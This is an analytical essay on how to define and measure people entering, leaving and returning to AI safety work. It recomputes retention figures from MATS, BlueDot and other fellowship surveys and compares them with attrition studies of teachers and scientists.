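In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began leading a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. It announced this on 31 August. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described the 150 as having moved to "security work", so anyone classifying these moves from that article would miss reliability and privacy.

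If all three kinds of work count as AI safety, the field gained 150 people, nearly four times the 40 safety FTEs listed for Anthropic in the 2025 field count and a quarter of that count's total for technical work. If none of them count, the field gained nobody, and a safety researcher left AI safety when she joined the effort. A coder can't count the 150 as joining the field and also count her as leaving it.

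Some of these jobs count as AI safety work under the content test, and others don't. The effort included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send model weights out or for an AI agent to reach the internet. An engineer who did this was doing AI safety work, but one who spent the spring making the chatbot crash less often was not. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and one change could protect both.

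Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* supports treating the three destinations differently. It lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but not reliability or privacy, as the areas where the company especially needs to improve its preparedness. It defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. Anthropic's August post doesn't divide the 150 among the three kinds of work, so anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them could have entered AI safety.

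The gain was also mostly temporary. Anthropic set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Adding the announced 150 people to a headcount for 31 August would probably have included many who were back on product work. Three months of AI safety work would come to 37.5 FTEs for the year if all 150 had done it, and 12.5 if only a third had.

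If the engineers count as joining the field, they must also count as leaving it. Suppose the field has 1,100 people in March, the 150 engineers join in April, and all of them return to product work by July while everyone else stays. Retention from March to October is 100%, because the engineers were not in the starting group. Retention from May to October is 88% (1,100 ÷ 1,250), even though only the engineers left.

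Judging people by their work over a whole year keeps a short spell in security from counting as entering or leaving AI safety. For example, an engineer and a safety researcher might both spend three months on the same security effort, then nine months on products and safety experiments respectively. The same rule counts only the researcher as working in AI safety that year, because of what each did in the other nine months.

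The motive test would exclude most of the engineers even while they were protecting weights, because they had joined Anthropic to build products and the company reassigned them. Some may have welcomed the change because they worry about AI risk. Researchers could survey the engineers on whether they would have chosen the work themselves and whether they wanted to stay when it ended.

A later reassignment at Anthropic is easier to classify. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. These destinations are mostly near the top of the table, and the many people who came from capabilities work would count as entries if they stayed for most of a year. Anyone who then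 went back to pretraining would count as an exit.

### Academic posts

One of the alumni who answered MATS in 2024 was a postdoc "in academia on non-alignment topics" who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Under the content test, this person has left AI safety work because their job is about something else. That would change if the spare-time work took more time than the job, which is unlikely for a full-time postdoc. Under the motive test, the answer depends on why they took the post. They may have wanted research experience for a later safety job, or they may have found a subject they liked better.

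MATS printed this answer as a representative description of alumni's work but didn't say which category the postdoc chose. If it was "Conducting alignment research independently", the postdoc is part of the 78% whom MATS reports as doing alignment work. With 72 respondents, reclassifying one person changes that figure by only 1.4 percentage points, but the same doubt could apply to others who gave an academic job as their main occupation.

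Two other alumni had returned to universities and stayed in the field. One was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project at Imperial College London, and the other was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford while continuing research that began at MATS. Counting every university post as a departure would misclassify both. A person's recent papers, thesis topic and what their grant pays for are better evidence of whether they have left.

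Academics can also change fields without changing jobs. A professor can usually choose a new topic when a grant ends, while a postdoc may have to work on whatever the supervisor's grant covers. One MATS alumnus said the program had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor, because they had left for a while to do unrelated work. Another alumnus had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their advisor was planning a course on safety. If that course took a tenth of the advisor's year, it would add 0.1 FTE to the field without adding a new member.

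### Is part-time work a status or a fraction?

The postdoc could be scored as out of the field or as a small fraction of an FTE. Four hours of alignment work in a standard 40-hour week would be 0.1 FTE. Both scores are correct because yes-or-no statuses count the people whose main work is AI safety, while FTEs measure how much working time the field receives.

A test that requires most of a person's working time to go to safety can classify two people differently even when they spend the same number of hours on safety. Suppose one researcher works 20 hours a week, all of it on safety, and looks after her children the rest of the time. Another works 60 hours, with 20 on safety and 40 on an unrelated machine learning project. Each contributes 0.5 FTE to safety, but only the first counts as working in the field.

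MATS has figures that show how much the scoring can matter. It followed up 18 of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension about five months after the program ended. It found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, which corresponds to 11 and 4 people. The same answers give several possible results:

| How the four part-timers are scored | Share in AI safety |
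|---|---|
| Out | 61% |
| One day a week each (0.2 FTE) | 66% |
| Half-time each (0.5 FTE) | 72% |
| In | 83% |

The report on the extension uses the broadest of these when it says that only 17% were not working on AI safety and that 17% had not found employment. If those are the same three people, everyone with a job was doing at least some safety work, including someone whom MATS lists as building skills in industry outside AI safety. That person may have had a safety project in the evenings, or the scoring may have been generous. With 18 people, classifying one person differently changes the result by almost 6 percentage points.

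A retention study should use the yes-or-no status for its main figure, since retention is about people, and report an FTE figure beside it. The FTE figure should be the starting group's current FTEs divided by its FTEs at the start. This can exceed 100%. If ten half-time researchers all went full-time, it would be 200%, even though nobody had joined.

Counting in FTEs also weights all hours equally. Ten postdocs who each think about alignment for four hours a week add up to one FTE, but they will probably finish fewer experiments than one person working on it full-time. They might still matter more than one FTE if some are likely to return to the field full-time.

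### Skills for a later safety job

In 2023, some critics thought field-building programs were training more aspiring researchers than the field had jobs for. Kidd replied on behalf of MATS that the program still succeeds with alumni who return to a university or a company if they do more work relevant to alignment there or gain skills that later help them get alignment jobs.

The first half of this claim is easy to check at the time. If someone returns to a university and writes a safety thesis that she would not otherwise have written, the program has made a difference, and a content test will count her as still in the field. The second half depends on what happens later. Almost anyone in a technical job gains skills that a safety employer could use, so if gaining them is enough, nearly every alumnus who takes such a job is a success. As with skills learned in capabilities work, the claim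 is informative only if people come back and their time away makes them more useful.

Experience gained elsewhere could help. In a survey at the end of the 2024 extension, at least 60% of the 16 respondents worried about technical readiness, including top labs' requirement for three to five years of engineering experience. People can get that experience at an ordinary software company but not in a 12-week fellowship. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers filling senior operations jobs also struggle to find experience, and mostly see committed people who are too junior or experienced people who aren't committed to the mission. An alumnus who spent five years running a company's finances and still cared about AI risk would have both the experience and the commitment.

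But she might not find it easy to return. The same review says that moving from business into AI safety as a senior operator can take "insane amounts of effort". Engineers may have an easier time, particularly in information security, where demand is high and few programs train people. Her interest may also fade while she is away. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey said that MATS had slowed their interest and involvement, so some people may leave with little wish to return.

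To test Kidd's claim, researchers could follow 100 alumni who took jobs outside AI safety and compare them with 100 applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected and who took similar jobs. Suppose 15 of the alumni are in safety roles by the end of the study. If 14 of the rejected applicants are too, the program probably made little difference to whether people like these entered the field. If only 3 are, the program may account for about 12 of the alumni's returns to safety work. The researchers would also have to record which rejected applicants joined another fellowship, because that could hide some of the benefit of attending one.

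Even a high rate of return would not show that the years away were useful. The researchers running the study should ask employers whether they would have hired the same people straight after the program, and for what kind of job. The skills argument would fail if most people who returned got junior jobs they could have had straight after the program. It would look much stronger if employers had first rejected them for lack of experience and later hired them to lead teams.

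There seem to be no published data on how many alumni come back. The 2024 survey and the extension follow-up each describe people's work at about one date. The later figure of 80% combines alumni who went straight into safety with any who spent two years in industry first, so it doesn't show how many returned. MATS could start by contacting the 72 survey respondents again and asking those who were outside AI safety in 2024, including the postdoc, what they have done since.

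## When does a gap between positions become an exit?

Counting returns to AI safety requires a rule for when a person has left. That rule is harder to set than it would be if everyone held a permanent job, because much of the field's junior work happens on fellowships and short grants, and people can spend weeks or months between them. A MATS job advertisement, *Extension Program Manager*, lists independent research funding and further research among fellows' possible next steps, so even someone who finishes the longer extension may move to another temporary arrangement.

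A survey taken on a single date will find some of these people between positions. Suppose a researcher works in six-month posts with gaps of about two months between them. She is between posts for two months in every eight, so a survey on a random date has a 25% chance of finding her without one. If 100 people work this way, and their dates vary enough to spread out the gaps, a study that starts with all 100 in posts and checks again three years later will report retention of about 75%, even though nobody has left the field.

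A definition of leaving AI safety work needs a limit on how long a gap can last before it counts as an exit. Suppose someone finishes a 12-week fellowship in March and finds no other work until the following February. A rule based on most of her working time over the year would still count her as in the field, because all the work she did was on AI safety. A rule based only on her current work would count her as having left in April.

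### Eighteen fellows after their extension

The best published evidence on these gaps comes from 18 people MATS surveyed after its spring 2024 extension. The extension ran from 1 April to 25 July, and they responded in early December, between four and five months after it ended. All the participants had worked full-time on their research and nobody had dropped out, so all 18 were in the field at the start. Most alumni figures don't begin with a group who were all working in the field.

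Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, three had found work at established organizations, and three had no job. The other two may be the co-founder of a new safety organization, Decode Research, and someone building skills in industry outside AI safety.

| Who counts as still in AI safety | People | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of established organizations | 3 | 17% |
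| The same, plus independent researchers | 9 | 50% |
| The same, plus PhD students | 13 | 72% |
| The same, plus people without a job | 16 | 89% |

Counting the co-founder would add one person to every row. But 13 is right only if all four PhDs are on safety topics and all three organizations employ these people to do safety work. The second assumption looks doubtful because, according to MATS's summary, only 6% of the group, or one person, worked at a technical safety organization, and someone had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety.

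Half of the extension's 36 participants did not answer. The third row would be 13 of 36 (36%) if none of those 18 people was in an organization, a PhD or independent research, and 31 of 36 (86%) if all of them were. MATS says the answers fit what its staff had observed and heard informally from alumni, which makes both extremes unlikely but doesn't show how much narrower the range should be.

Having no job is different from having left the field. MATS counts any paid position as employment, whether in a company, a university or another program. By this definition, a researcher who lives on savings and works on alignment every day is unemployed, while a colleague who took a job at a bank is employed. A test based on the content of their work would count only the researcher as still in the field.

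Independent research may also be hard to distinguish from unemployment. Most participants had hoped to join a frontier lab, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and did. Several told MATS that they were in transition, or were doing independent research while they looked for something permanent. Two people could therefore have spent that autumn in much the same way, filling in applications and running experiments, and might have differed mainly in whether they had a grant. Counting only the one with the grant as retained would measure the funder's decision more than either person's commitment to the field.

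MATS accepts that people need some time to apply for jobs after a program ends, but it treats unemployment at five months as a partial failure of its own support. It attributes this partly to a shortage of safety positions, and also to weak backup plans and uneven technical skills. The shortage matters for defining an exit because someone who can't find a safety job may stop looking for one. The three people without jobs could have been close to an offer or retraining for another field, and a survey on a single date can't distinguish these cases unless it includes a question about them.

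### Moving from one temporary post to another

Some people fill the gap with another fellowship. Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 72 (11.1%) had done another one afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. He was surprised that so many repeated, since all nine programs are meant to lead fairly directly to a job. At ERA, 17 of 84 fellows (20.2%) went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 (6.9%) at MATS.

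One of Clay's readers thought repeat fellowships were probably fine. If a fellowship pays for a career change and provides a mentor, some people will need three months and others six, and a second fellowship gives people the extra time they need. On this view, a repeat fellow is still in the field and her transition is taking a while.

In a discussion of the field's working conditions, one participant argued that MATS's figure of about 80% of alumni still in AI safety may reflect people moving between temporary posts more than people settling into stable ones. The participant compared fellows to postdocs, who also face repeated selection for insecure positions, but noted that a postdoc's funding usually lasts years while a fellow's lasts months.

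The argument is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. If people mostly circulated among the named fellowships, we would expect more than 11% to have done another. But Clay's 11.1% probably underestimates circulation, because he included people who were still in their fellowships and hadn't had a chance to start another. His count of repeat fellowships also leaves out people who moved on to a research grant. Among the 18 MATS respondents, there were twice as many independent researchers as people at established organizations.

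A field can retain 80 of its original 100 people whether those 80 have permanent jobs or are each on their third grant, but it is more fragile if they depend on grants. MATS required people in its 2024 extension to find their own funding. This generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. If a funder's closure left 30 of those 80 people without money in the same month, retention could fall to 50% within a year, even if everyone cared about AI risk as much as before.

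A researcher on her third grant is still doing safety work, so moving between grants does not by itself count as an exit. A study can distinguish this movement from stable funding by asking the people it counts as retained when their current funding ends, and publishing the share who have at least another year.

### How researchers decide who has left teaching or science

People who study larger professions have had to answer the same question. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, compares teachers' jobs in two consecutive school years. "Stayers" teach at the same school in both years, "movers" teach at a different school in the second year, and "leavers" no longer teach. Between 2020–21 and 2021–22, 84% of public school teachers were stayers, 8% were movers and 8% were leavers (NCES, 2023). Among private school teachers, 6% were movers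 and 12% were leavers, according to the NCES page on teacher turnover.

The average public school therefore lost 16% of its teachers while the profession lost 8%. AI safety has no official figures that separate movers from leavers. That distinction would be worth copying, but the whole rule would work less well. Fellowships end on a fixed date, so none of the 18 MATS respondents could have counted as a stayer, even one who continued the same project with the same mentor. Most teachers also work to a common school year, whereas someone in AI safety could finish a fellowship, spend five months without work and start a grant between two annual surveys. Under the teacher rule, she would count only as a mover.

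*A Look at Returning Teachers* (DeAngelis, 2013) reviews earlier studies and estimates that roughly a quarter to a third of teachers who leave early in their careers eventually return. In one of those studies, nearly two-thirds of the returners had been away for one year, and over 85% for no more than three. A survey that recorded only whether people were still teaching would have counted all of them as leavers while they were away.

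Returners also affect the count of arrivals. They made up about 25% to 40% of newly hired teachers in the United States during the 1980s and 1990s. If a similar share of people joining AI safety organizations had worked in the field before, counting every hire as a newcomer would overestimate how many people the field had attracted.

AI safety researchers might return less often than teachers. Safety jobs are few and concentrated in a handful of cities, while schools hire almost everywhere. Some of the studies that DeAngelis reviewed also found that science teachers were less likely to return than other secondary teachers, which the researchers attributed to better opportunities outside teaching. Machine learning engineers have even better opportunities outside safety work. But people who left because a grant ran out may be more eager to return than those who disliked the work, so the teacher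 figures are a poor basis for predicting how often safety researchers will return.

The largest study of scientists uses publications instead of jobs to identify exits. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. They dated each exit to the year after the person's last publication. Their data ended in 2022, and they treated anyone who had published in 2019 or later as not yet classifiable. A scientist therefore counted as having left only after publishing nothing for four full calendar years, from 2019 to 2022.

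They then calculated how many people remained after each year. If *n* people are still publishing at the start of a year and *d* of them leave during it, the share who stay that year is 1 − *d*/*n*, and multiplying these shares together gives the proportion still publishing:

share remaining after *t* years = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × ... × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

For example, the 2000 group included 52,115 women. In the first year 2,530 left, and in the second year 3,985 of the remaining 49,585 left, so the share remaining after two years was 0.951 × 0.920, or 87.5%. This method would suit fellowship alumni because it can include each person for as long as anyone has followed them. Someone who finished six months ago would help estimate retention at six months but would not affect the estimate for year three.

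About a third of the 2000 group had left after five years, half after ten and two-thirds after nineteen. The 2010 group left faster. After nine years, about 42% were still publishing, compared with about 55% of the 2000 group.

Some of that difference may come from counting unfinished gaps as exits. A scientist in the 2000 group who stopped publishing after 2008 had 14 years, until 2022, to publish again and no longer be counted as having left, while someone in the 2010 group who stopped after 2018 had only four. The same effect could help explain why exits in the older group rose near the end of the study, from 4.6% of the remaining men in year 15 to 7.2% in year 19. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kwiek and Szymula found that only about 3% of the 2010 group typically published as rarely as every fourth year.

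The publication rule would fail badly in AI safety. It includes only people with at least two papers in indexed journals or conference proceedings. About 75% of participants in the MATS extension published their results in some form, including blog posts and code, but at most 57% had a peer-reviewed paper. The rule would miss many people who had just spent months on full-time safety research, as well as nearly everyone in operations and most people in policy. It would also count a lab researcher as having left if her employer stopped her from publishing.

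Four years is also too long to wait in such a young field. According to the 2025 field count, AI safety nearly tripled in size in three years, so most people in it probably joined too recently for this rule to record their exit. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that the rule has limits even in science, where it counts a professor who teaches full-time and no longer publishes as having left. They chose it because nobody has employment records for scientists worldwide.

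### Setting a grace period

An absence from AI safety work counts as an exit once it has lasted *k* months, a limit called the grace period. If the person returns after that, the return counts as a re-entry.

Take 100 people who were all in AI safety work in January 2024, and suppose that a researcher looks them up in January 2026:

| Situation in January 2026 | People | *k* = 3 | *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
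| Doing AI safety work | 70 | In | In |
| Away for less than 3 months | 10 | In | In |
| Away for 3 months or more, but less than 12 | 12 | Out | In |
| Away for 12 months or more | 8 | Out | Out |
| **Retention** | | **80%** | **92%** |

With no grace period, retention is 70%. The choice of *k* can therefore change the result by 22 percentage points, even when people agree on what counts as safety work.

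The limit also determines how many exits and re-entries the study reports. Suppose that 6 of the 70 people now at work had spent seven months away in 2024. With *k* = 3, they count as having left and returned, so the study should report 26 exits and 6 re-entries. With *k* = 12, they don't count as having left, so it should report 8 exits and no re-entries. A reader who saw only the second set of figures might conclude that hardly anyone returns to AI safety.

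Both retention figures in the table are provisional, because some people still within the grace period won't come back in time. Suppose that of the 10 people in the second row, 4 return within three months of leaving, 3 return later but within a year, and 3 don't return within a year. Of the 12 in the third row, 4 return within a year of leaving and 8 don't. The final retention rate for January 2026 is then 74% with *k* = 3 and 81% with *k* = 12. The two definitions now differ by 7 points instead of 12, but the researcher can't know this until early 2027.

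Anyone using a grace period should report people on short absences separately, as "between positions", and check their status again later. If an absence passes the limit, they should date the exit to the start of the absence, as Kwiek and Szymula did. Otherwise, with a 12-month limit, a wave of departures in June would appear in the data the following June.

Coders should time gaps the same way for everyone. A lab researcher who takes nine months of parental leave usually keeps her title, so a coder who reads her profile will count her as in. An independent researcher who takes the same leave has no employer to hold a job open, and with *k* = 3 the coder will record an exit. The coder could exempt parental leave for both or neither. DeAngelis notes that several studies found that teachers most often left for family or personal reasons, so this could affect a fair number of people.

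A sensible rule would apply the grace period only to people who are looking for safety work or on leave from it, and record an exit at once for anyone who has settled into something else. If a fellow starts a permanent job at a bank the week after her program ends and has no plans to return, counting her as in the field for another year would only delay recording her exit. This rule requires asking people what they are looking for, because a profile that ends with a fellowship doesn't show it.

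A long grace period also inflates a count of the field. Suppose that 2,000 people a year, spread evenly through the year, complete three-month fellowships and never do safety work again. About 500 of them are in a fellowship at any moment. A count with a three-month grace period would include 1,000 of them, and one with a twelve-month grace period would include 2,500, more than twice the 1,100 FTEs in the field count. Asking people what work they are looking for would remove some of them, but a headcount should still list those between positions on a separate line.

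The best way to choose *k*, the length of absence that counts as an exit, is to find out when people stop coming back. Suppose that 30 of every 100 teachers who leave eventually return, and that 85% of those 30 do so within three years. Of the 74 or so still away then, only 4 or 5 will ever return, so a three-year limit would misclassify few of them. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for AI safety. Three months is probably too short, because MATS has typically run one cohort in summer and one in winter, and an applicant who narrowly misses one may wait about six months for the next. Until someone measures when people return, a study could publish the length of each absence in broad bands and let readers apply their own limit.

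## How much do the estimates change with the definition?

Several training programs report that between 70% and 90% of their alumni work in AI safety. The Talos Fellowship reports 70%, MATS has reported 75%, 78% and 80% at different times, and LASR Labs reports 90%. Each program decided for itself what to count, so these figures don't establish that about four in five people stay. Where there is enough data to redo the calculation, other reasonable definitions give very different results.

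Most programs don't publish enough information to show how much their estimates change with the definition. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR's 90% figure appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's figure of 58 out of 83 alumni appears only in an appeal for donations.

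### MATS's 2024 survey

MATS reports a response rate for its 2024 survey, so outsiders can recompute the result. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. That means there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not answer.

Thirty-five of the 72 people (49%) were working or interning on alignment or control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups make up the 78% that MATS reports.

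More than a third of the people MATS counts as doing alignment work are independent researchers, and some of them may not have had secure funding. One alumnus, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now".

The 78% could also be too low, because it covers only alignment and control. One respondent wanted to "continue to work on AI policy in the US government", which fits neither category but is AI safety work if the policy concerns severe risks. MATS doesn't say what most of the remaining 16 people were doing. If all of them except the one in capabilities had jobs in AI safety policy, grantmaking or field-building, 71 of the 72 would be in the field. The real number is presumably well below that.

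The table combines these definitions with the two extreme assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

| Who counts as in | Respondents only | If every non-respondent is out | If every non-respondent is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| The same, plus independent alignment researchers | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Everyone except the person in capabilities | 99% | 45% | 99% |

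Neither extreme is likely. The non-respondents probably include a larger share of leavers, but a busy researcher at a lab could also ignore the email. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who are in the field, the share of all alumni under MATS's definition is:

0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × *x*

If 39% of non-respondents were in, half the rate among respondents, the overall share would be 57%. The 78% estimate is within 5 points of the truth only if between about 69% and 87% of non-respondents were in. That may well be the case, but the survey provides no evidence either way.

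Whichever result is right, it is a conversion rate and not a retention rate.

### The capabilities share and its erratum

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents (five of 72) were in capabilities work. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope. Two others had answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the data MATS used for its statistics. That left one person, and MATS corrected the figure to 1.4%.

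Adding the two late respondents back gives 3 ÷ 74, or 4.1%. MATS thinks this would be misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late. MATS is right, but it could have added all the late answers. If there were ten, including these two, the share would be 3 ÷ 82, or 3.7%.

The published share fell by a factor of five because MATS removed four people. The categories also overlap. MATS told a reader that some people on labs' safety teams had ticked both alignment and capabilities, so the person counted in the 1.4% may also be counted in the 78%.

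Non-response could matter more than the erratum. Alumni who now train stronger models may be reluctant to tell a safety program. If 9 of the 85 non-respondents had gone into capabilities, the share among all alumni would be 10 of 157, or 6.4%, close to the figure that MATS withdrew. Kidd has cited career data with eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which also suggests a share well above 1.4%.

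### MATS's 80% and 75%

In autumn 2025, an advertisement for MATS's ninth program applied the widely repeated 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. A few months later, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave "about 80% of alumni" without that restriction, just after listing a total of 446 fellows. Multiplying the two gives about 357 people in the field, but the original 80% didn't cover those who had finished in 2025.

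MATS now gives applicants a lower figure, saying that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, again leaves out the date and gives the 75% for "alumni", with the total number of participants now at 631. MATS does not explain alongside either percentage how it classified people or how it handled those it couldn't trace.

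The 80% and 75% figures describe different groups, so the fall from one to the other doesn't show that people left. Suppose 300 of the 446 fellows graduated before 2025 and 146 during 2025. At first, 240 of the 300 are in the field, which is 80%. A year later, 335 of all 446 are in the field, which is 75%. If 95 of those 335 are from the newer group, all 240 older alumni could have stayed. If 120 are from the newer group, the other 215 are older alumni, so at least 25 of the original 240 have left. To distinguish these cases, MATS would have to publish the current figure for the pre-2025 group separately.

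A second alumni survey doesn't settle the matter, because its figures are hard to reconcile. MATS ran it in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, roughly a quarter of everyone who had taken part in the program by then. The table of outcomes covers 106 respondents, and its percentages imply that about 101 of them (95%) were at an AI safety organization and about 86 (81%) were at a frontier lab. At least 81 people would then have to be at both, which is hard to believe even if a lab can count as a safety organization. The survey's written summary puts the share of respondents working at an AI safety organization at 50 to 80% or more in each cohort.

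About a third of those 106 had taken part in the summer 2025 program or its extension, so they had had little time to leave. MATS coded blank answers as "no", which would lower the percentages, but it warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. Comparing the 95% with the 78% from 2024 therefore doesn't show that retention has improved.

### BlueDot's count of its 2022 course

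BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. It judged from CVs and stated plans that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. About two years later, it searched their profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety-motivated work and sent out a survey. It found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety.

BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 ÷ 342 is just under 36%. A denominator of about 332 would produce 37%, so BlueDot may have left some people out, or it may simply have made a slip. The error is small compared with the effect of deciding which people to divide by which:

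- All 123, out of everyone offered a place, is a conversion rate of 36%.
- The 105 who were not in the field before, out of the 324 who could have entered it, is 32%.
- The 20 who had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied are 6% of the 342. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course.

The denominator includes anyone who declined the offer or stopped attending, and BlueDot kept poor attendance records that year. If 250 people finished the course, including all 123, the conversion rate for those who finished would be 49%.

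None of these figures is a retention rate, though they imply one. BlueDot describes the 105 as people who were not yet contributing when they applied. If so, the other 18 of the 123 must be the 18 who already worked in the field, and their retention rate was 100%, which would be remarkable over two years. But BlueDot may have calculated the 105 by subtracting 18 from 123, without checking which people were still in the field. In that case, some of the original 18 could have left and more than 105 newcomers could have joined. BlueDot doesn't report what happened to the 18, and a group that small wouldn't support a general estimate anyway.

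### Clay's 647 profiles

Clay's count in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is broader than BlueDot's or MATS's because it covers nine fellowships. He found that around 80% of the people in his data were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the information and his own judgment to classify each person, and he describes the result as directional rather than conclusive.

This can serve as a retention rate if a fellowship counts as AI safety work, because everyone then starts in the field. But the profiles have no common starting date, since some people were still in their fellowships and others had finished years earlier.

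Clay's sample is also not random, because he could include only fellows who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimates that they are between a third and a half of all alumni. If they are half, the share of all alumni in the field could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they are a third, from 27% to 93%. One reader noticed that Clay had found 218 MATS alumni when MATS claimed 446. The reader suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and didn't list the fellowship because its name means little to employers elsewhere. The reader thought it less likely that senior safety researchers had removed it to avoid unwanted messages.

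Clay's result is similar to MATS's, which reassured him, but the two results are not independent because MATS alumni make up a third of his profiles. If both counts miss people who have left, both could be too high even though they agree.

The estimate also depends on whether jobs at frontier labs count as safety work when they are outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, had such jobs. He made this estimate separately, in answer to a reader, and didn't say whether the 30 were part of his 80%. Excluding them would lower that figure to about 75.5% if they were, and including them would raise it to about 84.5% if they weren't. The 30 may not all work on capabilities, since labs also employ people in policy, security and communications. The reader wanted a breakdown by lab and role, which would show how many had moved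 to capabilities work.

Defining AI safety work by employer would change the estimate much more. Clay found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. If a study counted only nonprofit staff, the 80% could fall to little more than 40%.

### One cohort under four definitions

The published figures differ in their groups, dates and missing people as well as their definitions. An invented cohort with nobody missing can isolate the effect of the definition. Suppose that 100 people all had jobs in technical safety research in January 2023. By January 2026:

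- 52 still have such jobs.
- 13 do technical safety research independently, on grants or savings.
- 12 work in AI risk policy, grantmaking or field-building.
- 8 have a looser connection to AI risk, such as general security work at a lab, or a pretraining job they took to gain influence.
- 15 do something that nobody would call AI safety.

To compare studies of different lengths, we need a yearly rate. If the same share *s* of the group stays each year, the share left after *t* years is R = *s*^*t*. The share that stays each year is therefore R^(1/*t*), and the yearly exit rate is:

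yearly exit rate = 1 − R^(1/*t*)

Dividing the total loss by the number of years understates the annual rate, because each year's loss comes out of a smaller group. If 52 of 100 people remain after three years, this method gives 48% ÷ 3 = 16% a year, but losing 16% each year would leave 59 people.

| Who counts as in | Retention after 3 years | Yearly exit rate | Time until half have left |
|---|---|---|---|
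| Employed technical researchers | 52% | 19.6% | 3.2 years |
| The same, plus independent researchers | 65% | 13.4% | 4.8 years |
| The same, plus policy, grantmaking and field-building | 77% | 8.3% | 8.0 years |
| The same, plus any risk-related role | 85% | 5.3% | 12.8 years |

The highest retention rate is only 1.6 times the lowest, but the yearly exit rates differ by a factor of 3.7. A funder who wanted to keep the group at 100 would need to recruit about 20 people a year under the first definition and about 5 under the last. Either plan could be right, since only the first replaces researchers who moved into policy.

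Every row starts with the same 100 people because all of them pass all four tests in 2023. A real study using one of the broader definitions would also have to include the policy staff, grantmakers and others who met that definition at the start. They might leave at a different rate from researchers, so the table shows only what happens to these 100 people.

The last column is the most speculative, because it extends three years of data by assuming that people keep leaving at a constant rate. In Kwiek and Szymula's study of scientists, the older group's losses work out at 7.8% a year over the first five years but only 5.6% a year over nineteen. If the people most likely to leave AI safety also go early, it would take longer for half to leave than the table suggests.

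Converting a retention rate to a yearly exit rate requires knowing how much time has passed. An 80% retention rate means a yearly exit rate of 20% if it was measured after one year, 10.6% after two and 5.4% after four. No single length of time fits MATS's 80%, because it combines alumni who finished years apart.

Combining cohorts can make retention seem to rise when people are leaving at the same rate as before. Suppose 10% of alumni leave each year, and a program has three equally large cohorts that finished one, two and three years ago. They have kept 90%, 81% and 73% of their people, so the combined figure is 81%. If the newest cohort is three times as large as each of the others, the combined figure is 85%. A program that keeps growing will therefore tend to look better at retaining people than one that stays the same size. Reporting each cohort separately, one, two and three years after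 it finished, avoids this problem, and Clay lists retention by cohort among the questions someone could answer with his data.

### What a study should record

Readers can apply their own definition if a study publishes what people were doing as well as whether they were in the field. For each job, grant or period without work, the study should record the start and end dates, the employer, the role, how the person divided their time between tasks, and why they were doing it. If someone was between positions, it should also record what they were looking for. Readers can then count independent researchers, or allow a six-month gap, without anyone having to contact the participants again.

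These records would identify people, even without their names. Clay decides individually who may see his raw data for this reason. But a study can publish a table of moves, which counts how many people went from each kind of work to each other kind. Here is an invented example for 200 people over two years:

| From | To technical safety | To policy, grantmaking or field-building | To capabilities | Out of AI | Total |
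|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 84 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 120 |
| Policy, grantmaking or field-building | 3 | 45 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 20 |

The retention rate under any definition is the number of people who both started and finished in the kinds of work it counts, divided by the number who started in them. The rate is 84 ÷ 120 = 70% for technical safety alone and 45 ÷ 60 = 75% for policy, grantmaking and field-building alone. Counting the two together raises it to (84 + 14 + 3 + 45) ÷ 180 = 81%, because the 17 people who moved between them no longer count as exits. The table also shows 8 people leaving safety for capabilities and 5 moving the other way. A list of departures would miss those 5.

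The table leaves out what people did between the two dates, so the study should also report the number of re-entries and the lengths of absences.

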